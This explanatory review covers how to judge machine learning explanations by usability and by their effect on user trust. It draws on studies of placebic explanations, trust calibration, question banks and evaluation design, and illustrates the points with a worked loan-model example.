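# Usability and User Trust as Criteria for Explaining Machine Learning Systems

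## What usability and trust mean for an explanation

A machine learning model is a program that learns from data how to turn inputs into outputs. Because no programmer wrote its rules, the people who use it often cannot see why it gave a particular output. In this field, an explanation is information for a person about why a model gave an output or how the model behaves in general. An explanation can be judged by its usability, meaning whether it helps that person do a task, and by its effect on trust, meaning the person's confidence in the system. Whether the person likes the explanation is a poor guide to its usability or its effect on trust.

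A pension experiment shows the difference. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people in the United States to choose the age at which imaginary people should start drawing Social Security, the state pension. The best age depends on lifespan, marital status and the size of the pension, and almost none of the participants knew how. Everyone did ten practice cases and then ten test cases without help. After each practice case, one group saw only the correct age. A second group also read a substantive explanation, for instance that a person with a long life ahead should file late because waiting raises the monthly payment. A third group read filler, such as the statement that filing at 70 would bring this person the most money in the long run, which only repeats the answer. Psychologists call such filler "placebic".

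People who read filler were as satisfied with the software as people who read real explanations, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. In the test, they missed the best age by 3.05 years on average, compared with 2.52 years for those who had read real explanations and 2.87 for those who had read none. Only the difference between filler and real explanations is statistically significant, not the one between filler and nothing, so the filler didn't help but probably did no harm. These results call for caution because the system was an ordinary pension calculator with explanations that the researchers wrote by hand, and because the tie in satisfaction concerns only how much people enjoyed the software. The experiment could not establish a tie on whether the practice had prepared them well.

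### Kinds of explanation

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application. A local explanation gives the reasons for that one rejection, while a global explanation describes how the model treats applicants overall, for example that existing debt weighs more heavily than income. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach survey the main forms of local explanation in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*.

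A feature attribution scores how much each input, such as a loan applicant's debt or income, contributed to the output. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour near the case being explained and takes the scores from the simple model. Another, SHAP, divides the credit among the inputs with a formula from cooperative game theory. A counterfactual explanation states what would have to change in the input for the output to change, for example that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed 3,000 dollars less. An example-based explanation presents other cases, either the training cases that most influenced the output or past cases that resemble the present one. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested a model that gives example-based explanations in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. It estimates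 the age of a fetus from an ultrasound scan and displays parts of earlier scans that look similar.

An explanation can be clear and welcome and still be wrong about the model. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach warn that explanations made after the fact may not reflect what the model did, and that some methods give quite different explanations for nearly identical cases. Language models add another difficulty because their explanations are fluent prose. Many of them produce a long "reasoning trace" before they answer, and readers tend to take it for a record of how the model reached its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite evidence that it is not necessarily such a record.

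### Usability

The central definitions in this subject come from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017). *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* lists several things people want from a machine learning system besides accuracy, including fairness, privacy, reliability, usability and trust. It defines usable methods as those that provide information that helps users accomplish a task, such as a knob for adjusting the lighting of an image. A person turns the knob until the picture looks right, without learning or needing to learn anything about the algorithm behind it.

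The international ergonomics standard defines usability more fully. In the wording given by the European Union Agency for Railways under *Usability*, it is the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use". Put simply, it is how well, how fast and how comfortably given users can do a given task in a given setting. ISO (2018), which sets the standard, treats usability as an outcome of use, so no explanation is usable in itself. The counterfactual about the 3,000 dollars may be exactly what a refused applicant wants, but of little use to a data scientist looking for a bug in the same model.

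Satisfaction belongs in the definition because people abandon tools they dislike. But it is only one part of usability, and an explanation can do well on one part and badly on another. The pension filler did well on satisfaction but failed on effectiveness. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), a study of software that forecasts how a business process will turn out, counterfactual explanations improved people's performance but did poorly on satisfaction and simplicity. People liked rule-based explanations best and found them easiest to understand. Anyone who reports that users found an explanation "usable" should therefore say which part of usability they measured.

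### Trust, reliability and reliance

Doshi-Velez and Kim define trusted systems as those that "have the confidence of human users", and give the example of aircraft collision avoidance, the cockpit equipment that tracks nearby aircraft and instructs pilots to climb or descend when one comes too close. This definition describes the user's state of mind, whereas the definition of usability concerns a result that an observer can check by watching people do the task. The definition of trust also doesn't require the confidence to be deserved, so users could trust a bad system in the same way that investors trust a fraudulent fund before it collapses.

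The aircraft example hides this gap, because collision avoidance is a technology with a long record of testing. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves cite validation in practice as a reason why people can trust some systems without any explanation. Take the validation away, leave the pilots' confidence as it was, and the system would still count as trusted. (Whether pilots do what the equipment instructs is a separate matter again.)

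In everyday use, "trust" can mean reliability, stated trust or reliance, which are useful to distinguish. Reliability is how often a system performs correctly under stated conditions, regardless of what anyone believes about it. Stated trust is the confidence users report when asked. Reliance is whether users act on the system's output. Overreliance is acting on wrong outputs, and underreliance is rejecting correct ones.

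The trust people report is only loosely connected to how much they rely on a system. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely. Other factors also affect reliance. For example, a doctor with little faith in a model may still use its figure because there is no better one. Israelsen and Ahmed, in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, cite an experiment in which feedback about a system's performance raised the trust people reported but did not change their behaviour to match. They conclude that designers should aim at behaviour, which an observer can measure, rather than a feeling that only the user can report.

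The ultrasound study measured several of these quantities together. Ten clinicians estimated fetal age first on their own, then with the model's prediction, and finally with the prediction and its explanation. Adding the explanation slightly raised their confidence in their own estimates, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. It made no significant difference to their stated trust in the model or to how far they moved their estimates towards its prediction. Their average error went from 15.7 days to 14.3, a change that could easily be chance. With only ten participants, Nicolson and colleagues could have missed a modest effect on any of these. Still, the clinicians' confidence in their own answers rose while their stated trust, if anything, fell slightly, and a questionnaire with only the question "how confident are you?" would not have separated the two.

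Trust calibration is the match between a user's confidence in a system and the system's reliability. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, describe the ideal as trust that corresponds exactly to what the system can do and how it performs. A user can have high or low confidence in a system that is reliable or unreliable, which gives four situations familiar from daily life.

| | High reliability | Low reliability |
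|---|---|---|
| **High confidence** | A pocket calculator. People copy down the answer without checking, and the answer is right. | A satnav with an old map. The driver follows it to a bridge that closed last year. |
| **Low confidence** | A well-maintained lift. A nervous visitor climbs the stairs to the ninth floor. | An hour-by-hour weather forecast for a day two weeks away. Nobody plans a picnic by it. |

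People's confidence in the calculator and the forecast matches how reliable each one is. By Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, however, the calculator and the satnav are equally trusted, and the forecast is not trusted.

An explanation serves trust well if it brings users' confidence in a system closer to the system's reliability, and for the satnav that means lowering that confidence. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach describe a real case of this type, in which a system for evaluating schoolteachers reported that one teacher's quality had changed dramatically from one year to the next. The system relied only on students' test scores. An explanation that made this clear would have been good because it would have given the school's administrators grounds to trust the system less.

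Explanations can also raise people's confidence without justification. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people judged how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models are now old, but the finding is about how people read, and newer models write at least as fluently.

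That last result points to an ambiguity in "match". Suppose a system is right seven times in ten, and a user is 70 per cent confident in every output. The user's average confidence matches the system's accuracy, but the user cannot tell which outputs to reject. For someone who must act on one output at a time, telling good outputs from bad ones matters more than getting the average right.

### How usability and trust come apart

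An explanation can do better on usability than on trust, or the reverse, and the clearest demonstration of this is an experiment with puzzles. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 204 people a language model's reasoning about each puzzle, either as ordinary text or as a graph linking premises to conclusions, with the same content in both formats. Participants answered each puzzle, read the reasoning and could then change their answer. The reasoning led to a wrong answer in five of the fifteen puzzles. Some participants had verbal puzzles, such as working out an order from a list of clues, and others had visual ones, in which they completed a pattern of shapes.

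On the verbal puzzles, people who saw the graph followed wrong reasoning about 14 percentage points less often than people who read the text, but they found the graph harder work and rated it lower for usability and satisfaction. On the visual puzzles, people found the graph more satisfying, engaging and helpful, but they correctly accepted or rejected the model's answer about 16 percentage points less often, mainly because they rejected more correct answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a graph of arguments suits a problem made of arguments, whereas someone checking a pattern of shapes needs the shapes themselves marked up.

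Wang and colleagues use "trust calibration" to mean a measure of reliance, calculated from which answers people accepted. They also asked about trust directly, and those ratings did not differ significantly between graph and text on either kind of puzzle. A trust questionnaire alone would therefore have missed both the improvement and the damage, and choosing by satisfaction ratings would have meant choosing the worse format each time. The usability ratings measure how comfortable people felt. If the study had counted correct decisions as part of usability, as the ISO definition allows, the two criteria would have been closer. The participants were members of the public solving puzzles for a small bonus, so the effects may differ in size for people at work.

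### Three levels of evaluation

How much a designer can learn from a result like this depends on who took part and what they had to do. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of explanations by these two factors. In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task; for example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanation. In a human-grounded evaluation, people who need not be experts do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the explanation. A functionally grounded evaluation has no participants and uses a computed score, such as how few inputs the explanation mentions, as a proxy for the explanation's quality. The pension and puzzle experiments were human-grounded. The ultrasound study comes close to being application-grounded because its participants were practising clinicians, but their training does not cover judging fetal age by eye.

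## Working out what an explanation should contain from the user's task

A designer who doesn't know what the user is trying to do has no basis for choosing what to explain. The designer therefore first decides whether the user needs an explanation, then describes the decision the user has to make, and only then chooses the explanation's content and form.

### Whether the user needs an explanation

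Many systems do their job without explaining anything. Doshi-Velez and Kim cite ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. In their view, a system needs no explanation if its errors have no serious consequences or if it has proved itself in practice.

In their account, the need for an explanation comes from incompleteness, which arises when designers cannot fully specify a goal or hazard and so cannot optimise or test for it. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the error in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, but they can't do that for a hazard nobody has thought of. The makers of a self-driving car cannot list every situation in which it might fail. A bank may want its loan model to be fair but be unable to express fairness as a formula. A clinical system may aim to lower cholesterol and ignore whether patients will keep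 taking the drug. Two goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, may conflict in ways nobody fully understands. In science the goal is knowledge, which nobody can specify completely in advance. In all these cases, an explanation may reveal something the specification left out.

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion: interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while running the model as a black box is both. Shen starts from a "trust contract", which states what the model must do, on what data, and what counts as success. A model's trustworthiness is then the probability that it will fulfil the contract, given the evidence about its behaviour. Anyone who can run the model at will, on any data and any task, can gather that evidence without looking inside, so interpretability is not necessary. Nor is it sufficient, because reading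 a complicated program does not reliably reveal what the program will do. Software engineers test their code for this reason, and for some programs there are questions about behaviour that nobody can answer except by running them. (Shen allows that inspection may be enough for a simple model with a simple contract.)

Incompleteness is a problem for Shen's argument because it leaves no contract to test the model against. A bank that can't say what it means by "fair" can't score the model on fairness. Shen answers that the bank should do the hard work of defining it, but he concedes that a person may see from a model's workings that it is unfair and only later identify which definition it violates. He also concedes that black-box testing can take "enormous effort" in practice. A tester who can try any input still has to work out which ones to try. In one of Shen's examples, an image classifier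 used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. A tester could have caught this with pictures of sauce and no spoon, but only after thinking of spoons, and that idea came from an analysis of which features mattered.

Shen's argument also exposes a weakness in Doshi-Velez and Kim's. An explanation can suggest that something is wrong, but someone must run the model to find out how often the fault matters. Explanations are even less useful for reassurance. The spoon is good evidence against the classifier, but if every feature in an explanation looked sensible, that would be poor evidence that the classifier works, because the explanation might be inaccurate or the fault might lie elsewhere. Doshi-Velez and Kim concede much of Shen's case by exempting well-validated systems, and both works cite collision avoidance as a system that people trust without understanding it.

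The two positions are therefore compatible. If designers can specify and test what matters, they should do so, and an explanation adds little to the case for trust. Otherwise, an explanation is a way to find out what to test. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, still lists as an open question whether validating a model requires explainability.

Both arguments are about whether to trust a system, but people also want explanations for other reasons. A refused loan applicant usually can't run the bank's model, so they can't use Shen's remedy, and even if the model were perfectly validated, they still wouldn't know what to do next. Similarly, a pilot has to carry out the instructions of a well-validated collision avoidance system, and validation doesn't settle what the pilot needs to be told. A designer should therefore provide an explanation if errors matter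 and testing is incomplete, if the user needs more than the output to do their task, or if the law requires one.

Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, conclude from earlier research that explanations are often unnecessary and become useful when something surprises the user. They cite an experiment with a simulated diagnosis system in which explanations affected trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or the diagnosis was changing.

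### Describing the user and the decision

The designer should next write down who the user is, what they have to decide, what information they have that the model lacks, how much time they have, and the consequences of each kind of error. A goal like "Help a ward doctor decide within two minutes whether to order a second scan" is specific enough to rule out most possible content, while "Help clinicians understand the model" is too vague to design for.

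Working out what an explanation should contain starts with the user's decision, which determines which facts are worth giving. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM, one of whom worked on software that predicts late deliveries. Its users needed to know why a delay was predicted because their next step depended on the cause. They could do nothing about the weather, but they could fix a smaller problem with a phone call. A designer of a clinical tool said that doctors already knew how to choose treatments, so they wanted help with everything around the decision, such as the published evidence for patients like theirs, rather than the system's rationale for a treatment.

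Often the only reason to involve the user is that they have information the model lacks. A doctor with exactly the same information as an accurate model may have little to add. But if the doctor knows that the patient stopped taking a drug last week, the explanation should make it obvious that the model's medication list is out of date. So an explanation for someone who can overrule the model should include the input values it used and, where it matters, what information it lacked.

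Users have limited time to take in explanations. Doctors told one of the designers in Liao and colleagues' study that nothing mattered more to them than an uninterrupted workflow, and every added explanation threatened to interrupt it. An explanation should therefore direct the user's attention to the most harmful errors. If missing a tumour is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, the explanation should concentrate on the cases the model has cleared.

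### Factors in the task and in the design

Doshi-Velez and Kim propose factors that might make two different-looking tasks call for similar explanations. For example, preventing a medical error at the bedside and removing abusive posts from a website both require a quick decision about one case, so similar explanations might suit both.

One factor in what an explanation should contain is its scope. Someone who has to justify a particular decision needs a local explanation, while a scientist or someone looking for bias needs a global one. Another factor is the type and severity of the incompleteness. The gap may be in the inputs, costs, model structure or training procedure, and it may be wide or narrow. For example, a person may be curious about how self-driving cars make decisions, want to know whether a car is safe in cities, or want to check a list of specific situations in which it might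 leave the road. The remaining factors are the user's time and expertise. A plant operator must understand an explanation at once, while a scientist may spend hours on one. Experts group details into larger ideas, and they may prefer a bigger, more sophisticated model that confirms what they know to a small, opaque one.

A second list covers the design of the explanation itself. Doshi-Velez and Kim call its basic units "cognitive chunks".

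- **Form.** A unit may be a raw input (a blood pressure reading), a concept built from several inputs ("neurological disorder") or a typical example.
- **Number.** Ten blood readings and ten typical patients are both ten units, but a patient contains far more information than a reading.
- **Structure.** Rules and hierarchies can limit how much a person has to process at one time.
- **Interaction.** Units may simply add up, or the effect of one may depend on another. People may also find it easier to follow a relationship that always runs in the same direction, such as more debt always meaning more risk.
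- **Uncertainty.** The explanation may include probabilities, and it is unclear how well people understand them.

Doshi-Velez and Kim offer both lists as hypotheses. To test them, they suggest building a large grid that records how well people did on each real task with each explanation method, then looking for factors that explain the results. They admit this would be expensive, since every cell requires an evaluation in a real application, and propose simpler experiments to test one factor at a time.

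There is now some evidence on individual factors, such as an explanation's length and scope. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 100-person experiment by Narayanan and colleagues in which longer explanations with more chunks made people slower and less satisfied. Mueller and colleagues report that local explanations improved people's immediate satisfaction with a diagnosis system's decisions, while global explanations affected their final ratings of how well they understood the system. Both measures were self-ratings, so they don't show which kind of explanation led to better diagnoses.

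*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) compared forms of explanation by having 30 people direct a simulated self-driving car through a city. At each junction, an assistant recommended a turn and explained it with a sentence, a decision tree or a picture with the important regions highlighted. About 30 per cent of the recommendations were wrong, and participants had learned to spot signs of a wrong one, such as a mention of the weather. They accepted wrong advice less often when it came with a sentence than when it came with a highlighted picture. Decision trees took longer to read, but people made fewer consecutive mistakes with them. Even for one task, then, the best form depended on whether speed or recovery from error mattered more.

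Participants did not do best with the form of explanation they preferred, which is a reason not to simply let users pick the form they like. In a second experiment by Silva and colleagues, with 60 people, participants accepted more wrong advice when software chose the form by preference alone than when it also took account of their mistakes. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand and planted the giveaways, and most participants were students, so the ranking of the three forms may not carry over to other tasks. The gap between preference and performance also appeared in the puzzle experiment with argument graphs, and *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023) found that participants preferred forms of explanation with which they performed worse.

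### From the task to the content

The table below applies these factors to six common tasks. It draws on Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples and on Liao and colleagues' matching of explanation techniques to the questions they can answer. It is a starting point, and no experiment has tested it as a whole. Zhang, An and colleagues found no earlier review that systematically mapped explanation designs to different interfaces and audiences (*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, 2025).

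| Task | What the user must find out | What to include | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting one output | Is this output right in this case? | The input values used, the few that mattered most, relevant information the model lacked, and how often similar outputs have been wrong | Local, plus a track record |
| Contesting a decision | Is the decision based on a mistake, and what would change it? | The main reasons, the recorded facts behind them, realistic changes that would reverse the decision, and how to correct a record | Local |
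| Adjusting a control | What happens if I change this setting? | The effect of the setting on the output, preferably shown at once | Local |
| Finding faults | Where does the model fail, and what do the failures share? | Error rates for different kinds of case, the inputs the model depends on most, and examples of failures | Global, then local |
| Auditing for discrimination | Does the model treat groups differently, and through which inputs? | Decisions and errors by group, inputs that stand in for group membership, and results with those inputs altered | Global |
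| Learning about the world | Has the model found a real pattern? | The pattern in the field's own concepts, its uncertainty, and a way to check it on new data | Global |

Users need the least explanation for the task in the row on controls, as the example of the knob for adjusting a picture's lighting showed. They need the most caution when using explanations to learn about the world, because a feature attribution describes what the model uses, not what causes the outcome. For example, a model may predict asthma attacks from pharmacy visits, but closing the pharmacy would not prevent the attacks.

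Several techniques can often supply the same content, and one technique rarely covers a whole row. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) compares highlighted text, written explanations and step-by-step reasoning, and concludes that no single form is sufficient for all tasks. Designers who start from the technique instead of the task easily run into difficulties. In the *Position* survey, 18 of 43 respondents said they had found it hard to explain the results of such techniques to end users, and the same number said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality.

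### Finding out what users want to know

The table is only a starting point, and the designer still has to find out what particular users need. The best-known method treats an explanation as the answer to a question and begins by collecting the questions. Liao and colleagues compiled a question bank with nine categories. Three concern the model's input data, output and performance. The other six cover how the model works overall, why it gave this output, why it did not give another, what would happen if an input changed, what would have to change to get a different output, and how much could change without altering the output. They then matched the questions to techniques. For instance, a designer can use feature attribution to answer "why?" and a counterfactual to answer "why not?" or "what would have to change?".

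To see what the bank missed, Liao and colleagues collected the 170 user questions that came up in their interviews with designers. Of these, 124 (73 per cent) fell into one of the nine categories, 22 were too specific to one product to be of general use, and the remaining 24 led to five new kinds of question. The bank's coverage is decent, but the test included only questions that designers remembered or expected users to ask. Liao and colleagues also list factors that seem to affect which questions come up, such as the user's role and whether they are new to the system. They stress that these factors can guide a designer's research but do not predict what a user will need. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) turns the bank into a procedure in which users' questions determine both the choice of technique and the criteria for judging the result.

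Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, tested the question bank with people using a real system. They knew of no earlier study that had evaluated it directly with end users. They recorded 12 art historians thinking aloud while searching museum collections with image recognition software, and compared what the historians said with the bank's 49 questions. The researchers had to add 11 questions. Two were about settings that users can change, which the original bank had left out because it considered only settings made by developers. Others were about basic matters, such as what a button does and who made the system. The researchers also had trouble distinguishing some of the original questions, such as "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?"

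Designers can find out what users want explained before there is any software to try. For *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues (2026) gave 13 employees of an electricity grid company written step-by-step descriptions of two programs and asked them to note whatever they wanted explained. The employees listed 153 needs, 105 about a specialist program the company had only recently introduced and 48 about Microsoft Teams, which they used every day. Two researchers sorting the notes into types agreed on about three-quarters of them, so most were clear enough to act on. Reading descriptions may work best alongside watching people use the software. In a study of ordinary usability problems that Burgath and colleagues cite, only 24 per cent of problem types appeared both when experts read such descriptions and when users tried the software.

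The way a designer asks users about explanations also affects their answers. *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (2024) cites earlier findings that people tend to say yes when asked directly whether they want an explanation, so its survey asked open questions about past experiences instead. Designers can't replace such questions with guesses based on a user's profile. *Do Users' Explainability Needs in Software Change with Mood?* (2025) found almost no connection between people's explanation needs and their mood, age or gender, except that younger people wanted more explanation of the user interface.

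Knowing what users ask does not guarantee that the answers will help them. In *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), 24 people with little technical knowledge questioned a researcher about one of two systems before deciding whether it should be adopted. The systems were an algorithm that predicts job seekers' chances and a health-monitoring wristband for elderly people. Participants' confidence rose as they got answers to their own questions, but they still had difficulty finding the information they needed and judging how well they had understood it. Those who thought the system risky asked more about why anyone wanted to introduce it, while those who thought it safe asked more about how it worked.

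*Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts* studied a robo-adviser that recommends life insurance plans in France. European law requires such advice to come with reasons based on the client's characteristics. The researchers interviewed people about what they wanted explained and then tested explanations in a large survey. According to Schmude and colleagues' summary, explanations made with SHAP improved neither people's understanding nor the calibration of their trust. A question bank is therefore useful for finding out what an explanation should cover, but only a test on the real task can show whether the explanation works.

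### One loan model, four explanations

A loan model shows how much what an explanation should contain depends on the user. In this invented example, a bank lends 10,000 dollars for three years. It earns 1,000 dollars if the borrower repays and loses 9,000 if the borrower defaults. If p is the risk of default, the bank breaks even when 9,000 × p = 1,000 × (1 − p), which gives p = 10 per cent. The bank therefore refuses anyone whose risk the model estimates at more than 10 per cent.

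One applicant gets an estimate of 13 per cent. The model starts from 7 per cent for a typical applicant. It adds 3 points for a debt of 15,000 dollars, 4 points for less than a year with the current employer and 1 point for a late payment, and subtracts 2 points for a good income. Each 1,000 dollars of debt counts for 1 point. The applicant has in fact worked at the same clinic for six years, but the clinic changed its name eight months ago, and the payroll data list it as a new employer.

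**The applicant** wants the loan and has time to read a letter, but knows nothing about the model.

> We refused your application mainly because our records show that you owe 15,000 dollars and have been with your employer for eight months. We would have approved it if you had owed 12,000 dollars or less, or if you had been with your employer for at least a year. If either record is wrong, you can send us proof and we will reconsider.

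The letter includes the recorded facts as well as the counterfactuals so that the applicant can spot the bank's mistake. "You would have got the loan if you had owed 3,000 dollars less" is true of the model, but on its own it would lead the applicant to pay back 3,000 dollars to make up for that mistake. In the United States, as Shen notes, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires lenders to identify the main factors when they deny credit.

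**The loan officer** has ten minutes to confirm or overturn the refusal, and has the applicant's payslips.

> The estimated risk is 13 per cent, and the limit is 10 per cent. Three factors raise the estimate: eight months with the employer, according to payroll data (+4), debt of 15,000 dollars (+3) and one late payment (+1). Income lowers it (−2). The model has no data on earlier employment. Of 400 past borrowers with estimates between 12 and 14 per cent, 48 defaulted.

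The officer can see that the largest item contradicts the payslips, correct it and run the model again. The new estimate is 9 per cent, and the bank approves the loan. In this simple model the officer could instead subtract the 4 points, but in most real models the inputs interact, so only a new run gives the right figure. The line about past borrowers shows the officer that estimates in this range have been roughly right, which is a reason not to overturn refusals on a hunch.

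**The developer** wants to know whether the model has a fault that affects many people, and has days to look for it. It is most useful to start by comparing the model's estimates with the outcomes of 5,000 loans that the bank made before it adopted the model. For the 600 borrowers with less than a year at their employer, the average estimate was 11 per cent, but only 54 (9 per cent) defaulted. The developer would find the name changes by reading some of these borrowers' records, and could then split the group to see where the error is.

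| Borrowers | Number | Average estimate | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year or more with employer | 4,400 | 7% | 308 (7%) |
| Less than a year, new job | 300 | 11% | 33 (11%) |
| Less than a year, employer changed its name | 300 | 11% | 21 (7%) |

The model is right about people who have changed jobs but wrong about people whose employer has only changed its name. The developer should correct the data and keep the rule as it is.

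**The auditor** has to find out whether the model discriminates against women, and has weeks to do it.

> Among people who repaid past loans, the model would have refused 480 of 2,000 women (24 per cent) and 300 of 2,000 men (15 per cent). The applicant's sex is not an input. With the employment records corrected, it would have refused 340 of the women (17 per cent) and 290 of the men (14.5 per cent). Most of the employers that changed their names are clinics and care homes, where most of the staff are women.

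The faulty records account for most of the gap, and the auditor still has to investigate the remaining 2.5 points. The auditor can't decide from the figures alone whether a gap of that size is acceptable, because that is a legal and ethical question.

Any exchange of these explanations would leave someone unable to do their task. The auditor's figures would not tell the applicant how to get the loan. The counterfactual about debt, given alone, would not prompt the officer to check the payslips, and the officer would probably confirm the refusal. The developer would learn of one wrong record from the applicant's letter, but not of the other 300. The worst exchange would be to give the auditor the officer's list of reasons. Sex would not appear in any applicant's list, so the auditor could read a thousand of them and wrongly conclude that the model treats women and men alike.

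### What the EU AI Act requires

Providers of some systems have a legal duty to help people in the loan officer's position. The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess whether people are creditworthy. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. The Act does not prescribe a particular technique. A list of feature scores that loan officers can't interpret would do little to meet the requirement, whereas error rates and a plain statement of what data the model lacks would help.

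These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them through an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. Stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services (which includes credit) must comply from 2 December 2027. High-risk systems that are part of products under EU safety law have until 2 August 2028.

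## Testing an explanation on the real task

The most direct way for the bank to test the explanation it gives loan officers is to have them decide real applications, some with the explanation and some without, and see which decisions turn out better. Few researchers run such application-grounded evaluations, because professionals' time is expensive. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites reviews in which they make up about 5 per cent of all evaluations of explanations.

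### What to measure

The three parts of the ISO definition of usability each suggest a measure. ISO 9241-11, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), defines effectiveness as the accuracy and completeness with which users achieve their goals. Efficiency is the resources they use in relation to the results, and satisfaction is how far their physical, mental and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations. The standard, which ISO confirmed as current in 2023, does not prescribe a method of evaluation, so the designer has to choose the measures.

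The usual measure of effectiveness is the percentage of correct decisions, which is enough only if all errors cost about the same. In the loan example, refusing ten people who would have repaid costs the bank 10,000 dollars, while lending to ten people who default costs it 90,000 dollars. In such cases, the total money lost is a better measure.

The simplest measure of efficiency is time per decision, but it counts quick wrong decisions as efficient. If officers take 60 seconds per application and get 80 per cent right, they spend 75 seconds per correct decision. If an explanation raises their accuracy to 85 per cent but they take 90 seconds per application, each correct decision takes 106 seconds. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the errors do. The extra time can be large. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people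 took 140 per cent longer to answer questions with a graph-like explanation, while ordinary heatmaps added no time. Adding interactive arrows to the graph cut the time by 30 per cent and improved accuracy.

Users can rate their satisfaction with the explanation on a five-point scale after each case or at the end. Zhang and colleagues also list NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task was, among the common tools.

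The designer should decide before the test which measure to judge the explanation by. If an explanation has no effect and the designer checks ten unrelated measures, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will look statistically significant.

### Comparison groups

A result means little without something to compare it with. The full set of comparisons for the loan officer would look like this.

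| Group | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Officer alone | How good the decisions are without any help |
| Model alone | Whether the officer adds anything to the model |
| Officer with the model's risk estimate | How much the estimate helps without an explanation |
| The same, plus the explanation | How much the explanation adds to the estimate |
| The same, plus an uninformative explanation | Whether merely having something to read changes decisions |
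| The same, plus an explanation by an experienced officer | How much a good explanation could help |

The most important comparison is between people who see only a model's prediction and people who also see an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction and 88.5 per cent with the prediction and an explanation. The prediction accounted for 5.2 points of the 6-point gain, and the remaining 0.8 could easily be chance. Comparing only the first and last figures would wrongly credit the explanation with the whole gain. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, criticise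 an early study of anaesthetists for comparing doctors who had both a prediction and an explanation with doctors who had neither.

An explanation's effect on people's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the model is alone. In *Development and evaluation of a deep incremental learning system for mammography*, which did not test explanations, four radiologists were right 77 per cent of the time alone and 80 per cent with the model's help, while the model alone was right 90 per cent of the time. If an explanation had then raised the radiologists to 85 per cent, it might have done so only by persuading them to agree with the model more often, and they would have done better by always following the model.

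An uninformative explanation should match the real one in length and layout, like the filler in the pension experiment. If it helps just as much, the benefit doesn't come from the real explanation's content. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the human explanation an important baseline. The expert should explain the model's output without knowing the right answer. If even the expert's explanation doesn't help, a better algorithm for generating explanations probably won't either, and the designer should look again at the task.

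A designer who can't afford six groups should keep the third and fourth and add the model alone, which needs no participants.

### How many people a test needs

Small improvements take a surprising number of decisions to detect. Say officers with the model's estimate are right 80 per cent of the time, and the bank would consider the explanation worthwhile if it raised that to 85 per cent. By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing an effect where there is none (the significance level) and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real (the power). The standard formula for the number of decisions in each group is then

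n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15] ÷ (0.85 − 0.80)² ≈ 900

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the chosen significance level and power.

This formula assumes that the decisions are independent, as if 900 different officers each decided one application. In practice each officer decides several, and a good officer tends to be right on all of them. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in correctness that comes from differences between officers. With m decisions per officer, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 20 decisions each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so each group needs about 1,760 decisions, or 88 officers. The 0.05 is an assumption, and a pilot study would give a better figure.

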